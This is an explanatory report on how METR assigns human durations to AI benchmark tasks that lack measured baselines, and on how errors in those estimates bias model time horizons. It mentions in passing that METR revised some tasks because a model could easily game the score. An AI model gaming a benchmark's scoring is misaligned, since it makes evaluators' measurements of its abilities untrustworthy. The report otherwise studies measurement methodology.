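# Researcher-estimated durations for tasks without measured human baselines

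## Task durations, measured and estimated

A time horizon measures an AI model's ability by how long tasks take skilled people. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports one of around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do, but their running time isn't used to calculate the time horizon.

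Placing a model on this scale requires a human duration for each task in the test, which is the working time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR has measured this time for many tasks by paying people to do them and timing the work. For others, including most of the longest, it has no usable measurement, so a researcher or an outside expert has estimated the time.

### From durations to a time horizon

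METR runs each model several times on each task and records how often it succeeds. It then fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance that the model completes the task, and t is the task's human duration. The model's 50% time horizon is h, and the slope β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The fit takes t as given and finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is σ(0), or one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

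With β = 1, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). A model with a two-hour horizon then has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. This slope makes the 80% time horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is close to the measurements by Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The durations enter only through the ratio of h to t. Doubling every duration in the suite would therefore double every model's fitted horizon without changing how well the curve fits, so the models' results would not reveal such an error. As ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the fit also treats each t as exact, so it makes no distinction between the average of several careful measurements and a rough guess.

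### How a baseline becomes a duration

A baseline is a person's timed attempt at a task under set conditions, and a baseliner is someone paid to make one. Most of METR's longer tasks come from HCAST, a collection covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. HCAST baseliners worked in the same computing environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

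METR averages baseliners' completion times using the geometric mean. If three baseliners complete a task in 1, 3 and 9 hours, the geometric mean is 3 hours (the cube root of 1 × 3 × 9). The ordinary mean is 4 hours 20 minutes because the slowest time has more influence on it. Completion times tend to differ by multiples, as they do here, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted the models' success better than the ordinary mean did. In a January 2026 METR post on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa wrote that using ordinary means would raise the averages by about 25%.

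If a fourth baseliner gives up after 6 hours, the duration stays at 3 hours, because only successful baselines count. Kwa and colleagues excluded failures because many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, an interruption or the wrong expertise. The payment scheme also gave baseliners an incentive to guess quickly or quit early and move on to a task with better expected earnings. But excluding failures tends to make the durations too short. Kwa and colleagues expected this to matter most on longer tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. When ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data with failed attempts included, the models' time horizons rose by 28–47%.

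Even a measured duration depends on some choices about what to count. Researchers who estimate a duration don't have to decide how to treat failed attempts, because the estimate isn't based on any attempts, or at least none that METR would accept as a baseline.

### Why some tasks have no baseline

Some tasks have no measured human baseline because METR asked nobody to attempt them, no baseliner chose them, or everyone who attempted them failed, according to a March 2026 note on METR's modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

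Baseliner failures alone can leave a fair number of tasks without a measured duration. METR typically collected about four attempts per task. If each baseliner has a 40% chance of success, all four will fail on about one task in eight, and at a 20% chance, on about two in five. These tasks are disproportionately hard, so the measured durations are a poor guide to how long the unmeasured tasks would take.

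Baselines for long tasks are also expensive. One of the paper's authors, commenting under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, put the spending on baselines at over $150,000, excluding infrastructure. Kwa and colleagues priced a human expert at $143.61 an hour when they compared the costs of models and people. At that rate, four attempts at a 30-hour task would cost about $17,000, and all four might fail. METR also paid baseliners for at most eight hours per task, which made it hard to time much longer tasks.

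Long tasks are the least likely to have measured times, because they cost the most to baseline and people fail them most often. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an enlarged version of the suite, had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### What stands in for a baseline

The easiest substitute for a measured baseline is a forecast by the person who wrote the task. The task author can make one before anyone has attempted the work, and for some tasks researchers later check it against real baselines. Knowing what a solution requires helps the author forecast, but it also makes it hard to imagine the wrong turns that someone without that knowledge would take.

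An estimate can also draw on a QA run, in which a person tries the task to make sure that it works. Kwa and colleagues had people complete every task at least once, so even a task without a baseline usually had some evidence of how long it took. They excluded many of these attempts from the baseline data because in-house staff had made them or because the method differed. When a task had no successful baseline, they estimated its duration partly from the length of QA runs and the measured durations of similar tasks.

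When a task requires specialised knowledge, the researcher may consult an outside expert. The expert may never have opened the task, and would then have to imagine the work from a description.

Some benchmarks provide only a range for each task's duration. SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues from open-source software projects, and its annotators sorted each one into a time bracket: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or over four hours. Kwa and colleagues needed a single number per task to calculate time horizons, so they took the geometric mean of each bracket's ends. They therefore counted every issue in the one-to-four-hour bracket as a two-hour task, which could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction even when the annotator chose the right bracket. The top bracket has no upper end, so the researchers picked 16 hours, which gave its issues a duration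 of eight hours.

RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, avoids estimating durations by fixing them in advance. Its baseliners were told to get the best score they could in eight hours, so the baselines measure scores rather than completion times. METR rates every task at eight hours and counts a model as successful if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The eight-hour rating is correct by definition, but it depends on the score the researchers chose to require, since a lower one would have made the same problem a shorter task.

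Language models can also estimate task durations. *weirdml time horizons* used their estimates of human completion times for a different benchmark and found that horizons doubled roughly every five months. Its author did not rule out that the estimates caused one pattern in the results.

### Log error, bias and noise

The log error of an estimate is the logarithm of the ratio of the estimated duration to the true one. It is useful because the time-horizon formula works with ratios. In base 2, which counts doublings, an eight-hour estimate for a two-hour task has a log error of log₂(8/2) = +2, and a 30-minute estimate for the same task has a log error of −2. The first estimate is off by six hours and the second by an hour and a half, but both are off by a factor of four. An exact estimate has a log error of zero.

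Suppose a model's real horizon is four hours and β is 1. It then has a 67% chance of completing this task, but the formula predicts 33% because the task is labeled as eight hours long. The model succeeds twice as often as predicted, which raises its fitted horizon.

One such label has little effect in a suite of 228 tasks, but many of them can have a large effect if they err in the same direction. Suppose an estimator gives eight hours for a two-hour task, four hours for a one-hour task and 40 minutes for a ten-minute task. Each base-2 log error is +2. This is bias, and someone who knew about it could remove it by dividing every estimate by four. Now suppose the three estimates are eight hours, one hour and two and a half minutes. The log errors are +2, 0 and −2, with an average of zero. This is noise, and no single adjustment would correct all three estimates.

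ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals on models' horizons by only 14%, but a systematic error the size of the usual spread between people changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of the best models' horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense for a bias that affects all tasks equally, since it multiplies old and new models' horizons by the same amount and doesn't change their growth rate.

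A bias confined to long tasks is more troublesome. If only those durations are overestimated, the newest models' results improve while those of older models, which rarely complete a long task, hardly change, so progress looks faster than it was. Kwa still thought the long-run doubling time was fairly safe, because METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. But he passed on his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that, because most of the longer tasks have no baselines, a systematic error in their estimates could mislead METR about how much progress accelerated in 2025. One reason to suspect bias in any forecast of working time is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks ran over.

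When durations are noisy, the tasks that rank longest include a disproportionate share whose durations were overestimated. METR therefore expects most of its longest durations to be overestimates, which would inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models.

All these definitions depend on a task's true duration, which nobody observes. METR uses the geometric mean of successful baseline times instead. With only a few baseliners per task, some of an estimator's apparent error may come from who happened to do the task.

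### Whose working time?

A task's duration also depends on who does it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could complete in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time. The SWE-bench Verified annotators had in mind an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Security competitions record how quickly the first team solved a puzzle, which is a poor guide to how long a typical professional would take.

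The difference in completion time between people who know a codebase and people who don't can be larger than most estimation errors. Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers and outside contractors took to resolve a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A maintainer fixed a crash caused by a missing folder in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81 minutes. Both solutions received full marks.

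An estimate of five minutes for that bug would have been exactly right for the maintainer but would have a log error of −4 for the contractor. An estimated duration is therefore hard to check without a stated reference person, and task authors probably resemble the maintainer more than the contractor.

Skill affects how long a task takes, as does familiarity. METR's baseliners averaged about five years of relevant experience, and Kwa thought that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. No single choice of person is correct, but on the repository issues, the contractors' times matched the models' success rates better than the maintainers' times did. That is some reason to use newcomers as the standard, though the comparison covered only a few issues.

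## How METR's first task suites got durations for untimed tasks

Kwa and colleagues had baselines for 148 of the 169 tasks in their March 2025 suite and estimated the durations of the other 21. (Elsewhere they give the total as 170, apparently because they count seven RE-Bench tasks there and six here.) Estimates make up one in eight durations overall but a larger share among longer tasks, because 66 of the 148 timed tasks take people only a few seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. METR staff timed each of these 66 tasks three or four times in a purpose-built web app. All 21 estimates were in HCAST, where they covered more than a fifth of the 97 tasks.

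Among the longest tasks, estimates were the majority, and their share grew when METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026.

| | March 2025 suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, measured | 6 | 5 |
| Of these, estimated | 8 | 26 |

So the update more than doubled the number of long tasks and more than tripled the number of long tasks with estimated durations.

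### Why the estimates gather at the long end

The baseliners failed quickly more often as tasks got longer. Kwa and colleagues applied the time-horizon method to them and got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, meaning they would be expected to fail about half the time on tasks of that length. Kwa and colleagues thought this figure was artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged baseliners to quit early, but they had only these attempts to work with.

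If the baseliners' success follows the same curve as the models', with a slope of 1, someone with a 1.5-hour horizon completes a 30-minute task 75% of the time and an eight-hour task 16% of the time. If four such people try each task, all four will fail the 30-minute one about once in 250 cases and the eight-hour one about half the time.

The limit of eight paid hours also capped the durations that baselines could measure. Few successful attempts could last longer, so their geometric mean couldn't be much above eight hours. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* illustrates this with two imaginary tasks, one that takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another that takes anywhere from 1 to 100. If both tasks get a successful baseline, they end up with about the same duration, because only fast people finish the second task in time. The longest HCAST task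 in the 2025 suite has a duration of 30 hours, which is almost certainly an estimate.

### How METR arrived at a number

METR has described its method in slightly different ways. The 2025 paper mentions QA runs and similar tasks, while METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) mentions only a researcher and perhaps an expert. METR's page of current results lists expert estimates and completion times from QA tests as alternatives, so METR may have used the QA time itself as the duration in some cases. None of these descriptions includes a rule for weighing the different kinds of evidence.

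HCAST groups its tasks into families, so an untimed task often had similar tasks to compare it with. The 97 tasks in the 2025 suite came from 46 families, and the tasks in one family are to create crossword puzzles of different sizes. If baseliners had completed the 3×3 crossword but nobody had completed the 5×5, the researcher could start from the measured time for the smaller puzzle. The researcher would still have to guess how much longer the 5×5 would take, because it has nearly three times as many squares and each added word must also fit the words that cross it, so the work could grow much faster than the grid.

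A QA run avoids this guess because somebody did the whole task, but a single run can't show whether that person was unusually fast or slow.

Expert judgment matters most for tasks that few people could do. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), Rein, a METR researcher, described a task that he thought had never had a baseline. The task uses a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and the solver must find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Researchers have published attacks on standard MD5, but the solver has to know which attack is relevant, understand the algorithm well and adapt the attack to the modified version.

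Rein described this task as difficult more because of the expertise it requires than the number of steps. That makes its duration especially hard to estimate, because a specialist who has used these attacks before could skip most of the reading a general security engineer would need to do. Their times could differ by a factor of several, though either would be a reasonable reference person.

### RE-Bench's eight hours

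METR fixed the duration of the RE-Bench tasks at eight hours by design. Rein described them more loosely, as tasks that take machine-learning engineers roughly eight hours to do "decently well on".

The RE-Bench tasks may be the only tasks of eight hours or more that METR counts as measured. Kwa and colleagues assigned eight hours to six RE-Bench tasks, and the 2025 suite had six measured tasks of eight hours or more. Time Horizon 1.1 has five of each. The limit on paid time also makes it unlikely that an HCAST task had a measured duration of eight hours. The inference is reasonable, but METR's announcement doesn't name the measured tasks, and the inference hasn't been checked against METR's published task-level data.

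If the inference is right, neither suite contained any task of eight hours or more whose duration came from timing people until they finished. For RE-Bench tasks, METR gave people a fixed amount of time and measured their scores. The long HCAST tasks, eight in the first suite and 26 in the second, all had estimated durations.

RE-Bench durations also differ in meaning from HCAST ones. An HCAST duration counts only people who reach the target score. The RE-Bench target is an average, so many of the people who worked the full eight hours must have fallen short of it. Those who beat it may have reached it long before the eight hours were up, in which case HCAST's method would have produced a shorter duration. But RE-Bench baseliners could use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues warned may have raised their scores. Someone without such tools might need more than eight hours to match them.

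A handful of tasks with this fixed duration can greatly affect the newest models' estimated horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts on four of the five RE-Bench tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. When METR removed all the public tasks from the suite, including RE-Bench, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributed the drop almost entirely to RE-Bench. It thought the high scores were legitimate and noted that Opus 4.6 seemed especially good at optimization problems such as these.

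### What changed in Time Horizon 1.1

For the new version, METR removed 15 tasks and added 73 from HCAST that were not in the original paper but later passed METR's quality checks. It kept 155 tasks and revised the durations of 26 of them.

METR also changed the definitions of half of those 26 tasks. It says it generally changed tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily game the score. Fixing such a problem can change how much work the task takes, so a new duration doesn't mean the old one was wrong. For the other 13 tasks, METR changed only the duration. Those changes look more like corrections, but some could reflect new or reanalysed baselines, because METR uses "human time estimate" for both measured and judged durations. The announcement doesn't give the size or direction of the revisions.

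The larger suite's additional long tasks narrowed METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon. The upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR calculates these limits by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts at random, while keeping each task's duration fixed. The interval would therefore be just as narrow if the long tasks' durations were badly wrong.

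The update was still defensible. With only 14 long tasks, a few unusually easy or hard ones could change a strong model's horizon a lot, and waiting for proper baselines would have left METR with that problem while models kept improving. But while the update reduced the error from having so few tasks, which the confidence interval includes, it added error from estimating durations, which the interval leaves out.

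### One contributor's task

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* describes the one HCAST task its author wrote, in April 2024. The author had to recruit and manage a playtester to try it out, and both earned more if the playtester reported more hours. No baseliner ever completed the task. By the author's account, METR's main evidence for its duration was the playtester's reported hours, along with the baseliners' failure.

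The author vouched for both people's honesty but was uneasy that the arrangement rewarded exaggeration. METR's baseliners had the opposite incentive, since they earned a bonus for finishing faster than others. Even people who report their hours truthfully have less reason to hurry when they are paid more for working longer. Combining the two kinds of figures could therefore make a task look longer just because nobody had completed it under baseline conditions.

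The author also noticed that METR's dataset listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. If the easy version really takes no longer than the hard one, at least one of these durations is wrong. But the errors could be small. If both versions actually take 13.4 hours, each duration is off by a factor of only 1.34. The wrong order alone doesn't show whether the errors are much larger, or whether both durations are too long or both too short.

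Both reports could be accurate. A playtester might have spent 18 hours on the easy version, then reused most of that work to finish the hard version in another 10. The 10-hour figure would then be a poor guide to how long the hard version takes someone starting from scratch. The author's account doesn't show whether this happened.

In 2025, the reversed durations hardly affected the suite's results. With a slope of 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has a predicted 17% chance of completing a 10-hour task and a 10% chance of completing an 18-hour one, so it is expected to fail either way. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, such as Claude Opus 4.6, the predictions are 55% and 40%, so the choice of duration starts to affect the fit.

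The payment terms are a bigger concern because they may have applied to more than one task. If other contributors worked under the same terms, there would have been an incentive for all their playtesters' hours to run high. Any resulting bias wouldn't average out over more such tasks. The account doesn't show how many durations relied on reports like this, or whether METR reduced the reported hours before using them.

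A re-run of the analysis without the estimated tasks gave almost the same trend. The contributor thought that METR might have adjusted for the bias well, or that the estimated tasks might have been mostly too hard for any model at the time, so errors in their durations had little effect on the curves. In the comments, the contributor warned that these errors might matter more if someone used HCAST to test more capable models without another round of baselining. Time Horizon 1.1 has one fewer measured long task than the suite the contributor was criticizing.

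### Why METR accepted the estimates

One METR author, replying under the contributor's post, wished that METR had baselines for all its tasks but expected it to move to a different framework for arguing that a model is safe before it could get them. The same author explained that the team had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are very expensive to create. In METR's January 2026 post, Kwa likewise wrote that the team did the least work needed for a sufficiently robust result.

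Baselining the 26 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that have estimated durations would take 832 hours at four eight-hour attempts per task, equal to a third of all the baselining time behind the 2025 paper. Many of the tasks take longer than eight hours, and many of the attempts would probably fail, so a large share of the tasks might still have no measured duration.

METR also cared more about the trend than about any one model's horizon. According to another reply under the contributor's post, the paper's authors were most confident that horizons were growing roughly exponentially, less confident in the exact doubling time, even less confident in the horizons themselves, and least confident that any of these findings applied to real software work.

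An example from Kwa and colleagues shows why an error that doubles every duration affects their forecast much less than an error that changes the slope of the trend. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. At one doubling every 218 days, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, about 4.8 years after o1's release. If every duration were double its true value, o1's real horizon would be half as long, and models would need one more doubling, which would delay the date by 0.6 years. If the doubling time were really twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

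They also tested how noise in the durations would affect the trend, by multiplying each duration by a random factor based on how much baseline times vary and recalculating the trend many times. Kwa later called the effect minimal and cited this as a reason the missing baselines were statistically acceptable. But the test gave each task an independent error, so high and low errors largely cancelled out. It couldn't show what would happen if the estimated durations were mostly too long. The random factors were also based on tasks that people had completed, and an estimated duration could easily be further off than a timed one.

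### Tom Cunningham's worry

Kwa's argument about errors that grow with task length relied on the suite's wide range of durations, which span a factor of 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. If METR got the shortest tasks right but overestimated the longest by a factor of two, with errors growing steadily in between, the scale would have one doubling too many out of about 14. The doubling time measured over the whole period since 2019 would then be about 7% too short, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

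This argument doesn't apply to claims about a shorter period, which is why Cunningham warned about the 2025 acceleration in METR's January post. Models only began to complete many of the long, mostly untimed tasks that year.

The horizons in Time Horizon 1.1 show how much difference this could make. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had one of 320 minutes, an increase of 2.4 doublings. If the tasks that determine the first horizon had accurate durations, but those that determine the second had durations twice as long as they should be, Opus 4.5's real horizon would be 160 minutes and the increase would be only 1.4 doublings. The factor of two that barely affected the long-run trend would then have made progress during 2025 look 70% faster than it was.

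This is close to the worst case for an error of that size, because a five-hour horizon also depends on results from shorter tasks, many of which have baselines. The estimated durations could also be too short, in which case METR has understated the acceleration.

The contributor gave a reason to expect the estimates to be too long. Tasks with successful baselines tend to be easier than estimated ones, and excluding failed attempts makes them look even easier. Reports from people paid for more hours could also make the estimated tasks look harder than they are. Together, these biases would exaggerate the differences in duration around the lengths where estimates replace measurements, so models' progress would seem to speed up in that range. This is plausible, but some estimates used QA runs by METR's own staff, whose familiarity with the tasks could have made those durations too short.

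The change of suite doesn't settle the question. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 with the new ones. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, as might happen if the new long tasks had inflated durations. But the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, to less than four minutes. Errors in the durations of day-long tasks can't explain those drops, because models that weak fail such tasks whatever length is listed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

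By May 2026, the strongest models had reached the upper limit of what the suite could measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, it also noted there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

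## How far METR's estimates were from measured times

METR estimated the durations of some tasks before it had successful baselines for them, and later compared those estimates with the times people took. Alexander Barry reported in METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true duration. Single baselines were only somewhat more accurate, with about 80% within a factor of 3.

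If a task truly takes eight hours, four estimates in five should fall between 2 and 32 hours. Four successful baseliners in five should take between about 2 hours 40 minutes and 24 hours, though METR's limit of eight paid hours would cut off most of the slower ones.

### Where the factors of 3 and 4 come from

METR assumed that each baseliner's time equals the task's true duration multiplied by a random factor. It also assumed that the logarithm of that factor follows a bell curve centered on zero, so a person is as likely to take twice the true duration as half of it. To estimate the curve's width, METR took the tasks that several people had completed, treated the geometric mean of their times as the true duration, and compared the individual times with it. One width fitted all the tasks reasonably well.

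It then compared the estimates with the later baselines in much the same way. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm was 0.78 for a baseline and 1.05 for an estimate.

On a bell curve, 80% of values are within 1.28 standard deviations of the center. For estimates, that distance is 1.28 × 1.05 = 1.34, and undoing the logarithm gives e^1.34, or about 3.8. For baselines, it is 1.28 × 0.78 = 1.00, and e^1.00 is about 2.7. Rounding these to 4 and 3 slightly understates the difference in quality between estimates and baselines.

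Averaging several baselines helps, because the standard deviation of their geometric mean falls with the square root of their number:

| Source of the duration | Log standard deviation | 80% are within a factor of | Share within a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 | 49% |
| One baseline | 0.78 | 2.7 | 63% |
| Two baselines | 0.55 | 2.0 | 79% |
| Four baselines | 0.39 | 1.6 | 92% |

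An estimate has about an even chance of being within a factor of two of the measured time. If the bell curve still fits far from its center, about one estimate in 35 is off by more than a factor of ten.

Statisticians measure information by the inverse of variance, so one baseline carries about 1.8 times (1.05²/0.78²) as much information as one estimate. The estimates do better than one might expect, given that a researcher can make one without paying somebody for a day's work.

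An estimate is still useful once a baseline exists. Suppose a researcher estimated eight hours and the only successful baseliner took two. METR's procedure would set the duration at two hours. Combining the two figures, weighted by how informative each is, would give 3.3 hours. Durations combined this way would be within a factor of 2.2 of the truth 80% of the time, compared with a factor of 2.7 for the baseline alone. This works only if the estimates are unbiased, which METR's figures don't establish.

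### What the comparison can't show

METR didn't publish the average log error, so its figures don't show whether the estimates tended to be too long or too short. In its simulations, METR assumed this average was zero.

A large bias would fit the published result as well as no bias would. Unbiased estimates with a log standard deviation of 1.05 would be within a factor of 4 about 80% of the time. So would estimates that were typically double or half the true duration, if they scattered around that doubled or halved value only as much as single baselines do. METR could then make its estimates as accurate as single baselines just by halving them all if they were typically too long, or doubling them all if they were typically too short.

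The comparison also leaves out every task that nobody completed, because those tasks have no measured time to check an estimate against. Many of the estimates METR still relies on are for such tasks. They could be less accurate than the estimates METR checked, since whatever kept the baseliners from finishing may also have been hard to foresee. But they could also be more accurate, if researchers knew how long a QA run took or raised their estimates after watching people fail.

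Even among completed tasks, the limit on paid time makes long estimates look worse than they are. Suppose a task takes most people 20 hours and a researcher correctly estimates 20. If one unusually fast person finishes in seven, the estimate will appear nearly three times too long. So if METR had published an average error, it would have been hard to interpret for the longer tasks. Whether a small bias appears positive or negative could also depend on how METR averages the baselines, since METR (2026) noted in its January post that ordinary means would raise them by about 25%.

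The baselines are themselves noisy. In the discussion under Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a METR researcher wrote that there are often only zero to two baselines per task. When only one person has completed a task, noise in the baseline accounts for more than a third of the expected squared log difference between the estimate and the measured time.

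The 1.05 figure probably describes the estimates' own error, with this noise already subtracted, though METR's description leaves some doubt. In the same discussion, Barry recalled hearing that only 60% of estimates were within a factor of 3 of the average baseline time. An error of 1.05 alone would put about 70% within that factor. Adding the noise of one baseline gives a combined standard deviation of √(1.05² + 0.78²) = 1.31, which would put 60% within it, as Barry recalled.

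If the standard deviation of 1.05 still includes baseline noise, the estimates were more accurate than METR reported. With two baselines per task, the standard deviation of the estimates' own errors would be about 0.89, and 80% of the estimates would be within a factor of 3.1 of the true time. METR also doesn't say how many tasks it compared. If there were 30, the standard deviation would be uncertain by about 13%.

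### Why the longest estimates are probably too long

Even if estimates have no overall bias, the longest estimates in a suite are likely to be too high. For example, a large collection of tasks might have true durations that center on one hour, with a log standard deviation of 1.5, so that about 80% take between 9 minutes and 7 hours. A researcher whose estimates have the error METR measured might then estimate that one of these tasks takes 24 hours.

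A task estimated at 24 hours might take about that long, or it might take much less. Only about one task in 60 in this collection takes 24 hours or more, while about one in 12 takes at least eight. Many more tasks could therefore be overestimated at 24 hours than actually take that long.

The best guess is therefore a compromise between the estimate and the center of the collection. On a log scale with one hour at zero, the estimate gets this weight:

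1.5² / (1.5² + 1.05²) = 0.67

The expected log duration is 0.67 × log 24, which corresponds to 24^0.67, or about 8.4 hours. The true duration is equally likely to be above or below 8.4 hours, and there is an 80% chance that it is between 2.8 and 25 hours. The mean is higher, at about 12 hours, because a few of the possible durations are very long. There is only an 11% chance that the task takes 24 hours or more.

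By the same rule, a task estimated at four hours typically takes 2.5 hours, so the typical overestimate grows from a factor of 1.6 at four hours to 2.8 at 24 hours. Below one hour, estimates are typically too short, and a task estimated at 10 minutes typically takes 18. Noise in the estimates therefore exaggerates the differences between task lengths. If all the durations were estimates of this kind, tasks with estimates ten times as long would typically take only 4.7 times as long. Progress measured with these estimates would look faster than it was, even though researchers overestimated and underestimated equally often.

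Measured durations need a smaller correction of the same kind. A single 24-hour baseline would shrink to about 12 hours, and a 24-hour geometric mean of four baselines would shrink to about 20 hours.

The example probably overcorrects for many of METR's long tasks. If several people have tried a task and failed, it makes more sense to compare it with other long tasks than with the whole collection. If the collection had centered on four hours, with the same spread, the best guess for the 24-hour estimate would be about 13 hours.

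Researchers may also have made part of the correction themselves. Someone who would guess 24 hours from the description alone, but remembers that few tasks in the suite take that long, might write down 12. METR's noise model doesn't allow for this, because it treats each estimate as the true duration multiplied by an independent error. If researchers had made the full correction, their longest estimates would be as likely to be too short as too long. Comparing long estimates with their baselines separately from short ones would help to test this, although the limit on paid time would again make the long ones look too high.

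### What the errors do to time horizons

According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, or about 66, have durations estimated by experts. All of these should be HCAST tasks, so about two in five HCAST tasks would have estimated durations, compared with just over one in five in the original suite. Of the estimated tasks, 26 have durations of eight hours or more and about 40 are shorter.

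*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* re-ran the original analysis without the estimated tasks. The overall trend still projected that models would complete month-long tasks before 2030, and a trend fitted only to models since GPT-4o still projected this before 2028.

This result may not hold for stronger models, because an error in a task's duration matters more once a model has a reasonable chance of completing the task. If the task estimated at 24 hours really takes 8.4 hours and β is 1, the error lowers the predicted chance of success from 11% to 4% for a model with a one-hour horizon, but from 59% to 33% for one with a 12-hour horizon.

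When the contributor ran the test, the best models had horizons of about an hour or less. The comparison showed that errors in the estimated durations hadn't distorted the results so far, but did not show that the estimates were accurate. Repeating it on Time Horizon 1.1 would be harder because only five tasks of eight hours or more would remain. Those five are probably the RE-Bench tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 completes most of its attempts at them, so there would be little evidence of where its success rate falls to half.

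METR instead kept all the tasks and tried two ways of adjusting their durations. The simpler one capped them at eight hours. METR saw good reason to think that several tasks do take at least that long. With the cap, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, while those of older models changed less.

Some models' horizons stayed above eight hours even though the altered suite had no task that long, because their fitted success rates were still above one half at eight hours. METR concluded that extreme overestimates of the long tasks' durations hadn't caused the long horizons.

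That is somewhat reassuring, but the cap leaves many possible errors in place. If a two-hour task was estimated at 20 hours, the cap lowers the estimate to eight hours, which is still four times too long. The cap wouldn't change a six-hour estimate for the same task, and about 40 of the estimates are below eight hours. It can also introduce errors by shortening correct estimates that are above eight hours.

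### Adding noise to estimate its effect

METR's other method was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It involves adding more errors to the durations and seeing how the results change, since nobody can remove the existing errors without knowing what they are. If the added errors make a model's horizon longer, the errors already in the data have probably made it longer too.

METR multiplied each estimated duration by a random factor with a log standard deviation of 1.05. For a task with n successful baselines, it used 0.78/√n. It left the tasks that take a few seconds alone, because it had timed those differently and they barely affected the results. It repeated this 200 times at each of several noise levels and calculated the horizons each time. Then it fitted a curve to the results:

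h(λ) = h(0) × e^(kλ)

Here λ is the variance of the added noise divided by the variance of the noise METR believes the durations already contain. The actual data have λ = 0, and λ = 1 doubles the noise variance. Extending the curve to λ = −1 gives a guess at the horizon without noise.

For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. Solving for k from this reduction gives about 0.45, so doubling the variance would raise the horizon to nearly 19 hours.

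Noise in the time estimates puts some easy tasks among the long ones and some hard tasks among the short ones, so success seems to decline more slowly with task length than it really does. This lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope (β) of 1. It has a 73% chance of completing a three-hour task, and its 80% horizon is two hours. If noise lowers β to 0.7 but leaves the success rate at three hours unchanged, the 50% horizon rises to about 12 hours and the 80% horizon falls to about 1 hour 40 minutes.

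METR warned against relying too heavily on the exact result. When it added about as much noise as it thought the data already contained, the 95% range of outcomes ran from no change in Opus 4.6's horizon to an increase of 150%. The result also depends on the shape of the curve, and a straight line through the fitted values at λ = 0 and λ = 1 would put the noise-free horizon at about 5 hours. METR's rough estimate for frontier models was a reduction of about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

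Like the noise test that Kwa and colleagues ran, SIMEX doesn't correct for bias, and its estimate of error size comes from tasks that people completed. It also assumes that errors are independent across tasks, although a researcher who misjudges one version of a task may well misjudge the others in its family.

METR repeated the calculation with different success curves. One version capped the chance of success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Another gave every model the same slope, and a third used a Weibull curve, which is common in survival analysis. The table gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizons in hours. The unadjusted figures in the last three rows are back-calculated from METR's percentage changes.

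| Curve | Unadjusted | Adjusted for noise | Adjusted, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
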